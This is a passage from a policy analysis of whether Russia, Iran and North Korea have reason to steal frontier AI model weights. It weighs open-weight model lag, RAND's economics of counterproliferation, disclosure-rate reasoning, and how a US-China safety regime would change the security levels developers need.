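*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match an earlier frontier score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how long they take to catch up in the length of tasks they can complete, and also gives an average from the research group Epoch AI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures the delay in hacking ability, using an Epoch AI index of cyber abilities.

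| Source | Comparison | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability of Amazon Ergo, from the United States, on the same day | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Mozilla, citing Epoch AI | General ability, on average | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months |

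The delay is longest for hacking, the capability all three states can most clearly use. Defenders get the best closed models first and can fix the flaws those models find. A state that relies on open-weight models therefore attacks systems that defenders may already have checked with a better model. Stealing the newest model would remove this disadvantage for about half a year.

These figures probably understate the benefit of theft, because they compare released models. A thief inside a developer's network could take one the company still uses only internally. But an open-weight model is free, involves no risk of failure or retaliation, and is just as good for many purposes. Mozilla finds that either kind of model will do for tasks of under eight hours.

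Open-weight models make theft less attractive but not pointless. Russia, Iran and North Korea also don't control whether new ones will be released. The United States considered banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. If the leading developers stopped publishing their weights, these three countries would lose their best alternative to stealing a model.

### Falling costs bring in more thieves

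*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND in August, presents an economic model which suggests that more states will become interested. It assumes that an actor seeks an AI capability if it is worth more to that actor than it costs to acquire. Once one frontier AI model has shown a capability, copying it usually gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve and know-how spreads. More actors then have a reason to acquire it, even if policy stays the same.

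Suppose, using invented figures, that a capability costs $2 billion to acquire today and half as much each year after that, and that it is worth $10 billion to China, $1.2 billion to Russia, $600 million to North Korea and $300 million to Iran. At first, it is worth the cost only to China. It becomes worth the cost to Russia after one year, North Korea after two and Iran after three. A threat model that was right to include only China could therefore be wrong three years later, even if the other three countries' intentions hadn't changed.

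Sytsma finds that raising the cost of a capability most affects actors for whom it is barely worth acquiring, or not quite worth acquiring. In the example, quadrupling the cost wouldn't deter China, which would still gain $2 billion, but it would delay each of the other three by two years. If security works the same way, a developer that judges its defences only by whether they stop China will miss much of their benefit.

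The model is harder to apply to theft because a state can also build a capability or download it. Once an open-weight model offers the same capability, the state no longer needs to steal it. Falling costs therefore increase the number of possible thieves mainly in the months before a free version appears. Waiting for that version has a drawback, however, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a capability that has become cheap lags behind the systems that adversaries may be using.

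Sytsma concludes that controls such as export restrictions delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. The long-term remedy is to control the other things someone needs to do harm with a model. For a nuclear weapon, that includes enriched uranium, which will remain scarce however cheap AI becomes. Hacking requires little beyond the model, some computers and a few competent people, so governments have much less to control.

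### Has anyone shown that they want the weights?

There is no public proof that Russia, Iran or North Korea has tried to steal a frontier model's weights. The Russian hackers who got into Microsoft were looking for emails about themselves, at least at first. The North Korean code that ran inside OpenAI arrived through a library that millions of programs use. Iran stole university research before models like ChatGPT existed.

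As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft by Russia, Iran, North Korea or China. Yet hardly anyone thinks a developer should leave China out of its threat model. Developers include China because of its capabilities, its interest in AI and its record of stealing technology. The same kind of evidence should count for the other three, even though there is less of it.

The lack of reported thefts is more reassuring if most thefts become public. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a given state has already stolen a frontier model. If nine out of ten such thefts would become public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 1 percent. If only one in four would, the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. The experts who told RAND that most highly resourced state attacks never become public would presumably assume something like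 the lower disclosure rate.

Each state has a plausible motive to steal model weights. Russia's intelligence services already steal secrets from technology companies and would benefit from better hacking tools. North Korea could use a model to steal more money, or demand a ransom for not publishing it. Iran has hired hackers to steal foreign research on a large scale, and it can't realistically train a frontier model itself. There is a fairly strong case that these governments would want the weights, but only weak evidence that they are actively pursuing them.

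A government can also reassign a hacking team in a day, while a company needs years to build SL4 or SL5 protections. A developer that waits for proof that a country intends to steal its weights may well get that proof only when the theft happens. The lack of known attempts by a country is a poor reason to choose a lower security level, but it is a good reason to spend less on monitoring for that country, because a company can increase monitoring quickly if it learns something new.

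### If the United States and China joined a safety regime

Anthropic's policy contains a better reason for leaving out a state. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by "a credible industry-wide safety regime". The idea seems to be that a Chinese developer under the same rules would apply similar safeguards to any model it had, so theft by China would be less likely to lead to catastrophe.

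How much security the others needed would depend on who joined. The table combines the recommendation with the countries' earlier placements on RAND's scale. It assumes that friendlier governments with strong hacking programs, such as Israel's, would not plausibly steal the weights.

| Countries in the regime | Strongest attacker outside it | Operations to plan for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | China or Russia | At least the lower part of OC5 |
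| United States and China | Russia | Lower part of OC5 |
| United States, China and Russia | North Korea | OC4, possibly the bottom of OC5 |
| All of these plus North Korea and Iran | Criminals and insiders | OC3 |

If only the United States and China joined, the necessary level of security would hardly change, because Russia can probably mount operations in the lower part of OC5 too. Theft would become less likely because developers would face fewer operations. In the earlier example, removing China reduces the chance of at least one theft from 34 to 17 percent. But a developer that had planned only for China would then have no state in its threat model, even though Russia would now be the state that mattered most.

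The recommendation also leaves some risks unaddressed. A safety regime for developers wouldn't necessarily stop China's intelligence services from stealing a model for military use or hacking. If China did steal one, Russia could try to steal that copy, so China would have to protect it as well as the American developers protected theirs. Even then, the second copy would raise the risk. If Russia had a 10 percent chance of stealing the model from each of two independent sites, its chance of getting at least one copy would be 19 percent.

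To be credible, the regime would need a way to detect violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce an international AI agreement, finds that detecting hidden computing capacity is the part most likely to fail as the rules cover smaller amounts of computing. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability, so the limit has to keep falling. Better hardware also fits the same capacity into smaller buildings, and new training methods can spread the work over many sites. The regime might therefore lose its credibility over time.

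### How far the talks have got

The talks between the United States and China in 2026 are a long way from such a regime:

- **May.** At a summit in Beijing, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials supported the talks partly because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities.
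- **September.** After a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.
- **Early November.** The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
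- **Late November.** After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

The official statements from September, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the United States and China only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up the channel. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still calls it AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

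Anthropic's proposal is much more demanding. It thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations would be for outside bodies to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. The announcements from the talks don't mention any such body, inspections or penalties. Exchanging testing practices is a small step towards common standards. Another would be shared guidelines for releasing models, which Brookings suggests because both countries want to prevent attacks by terrorists and criminals. Neither step would give an American developer a reason to stop guarding its weights against China.

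The US and Chinese governments also don't act as if they are about to trust each other with their models. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using in cyberattacks. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

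If the United States and China agreed on strict rules, they might also stop their developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models. Russia, Iran and North Korea would then have to rely on older models or steal newer ones, so an agreement that made China less of a threat could give the other three more reason to steal weights.
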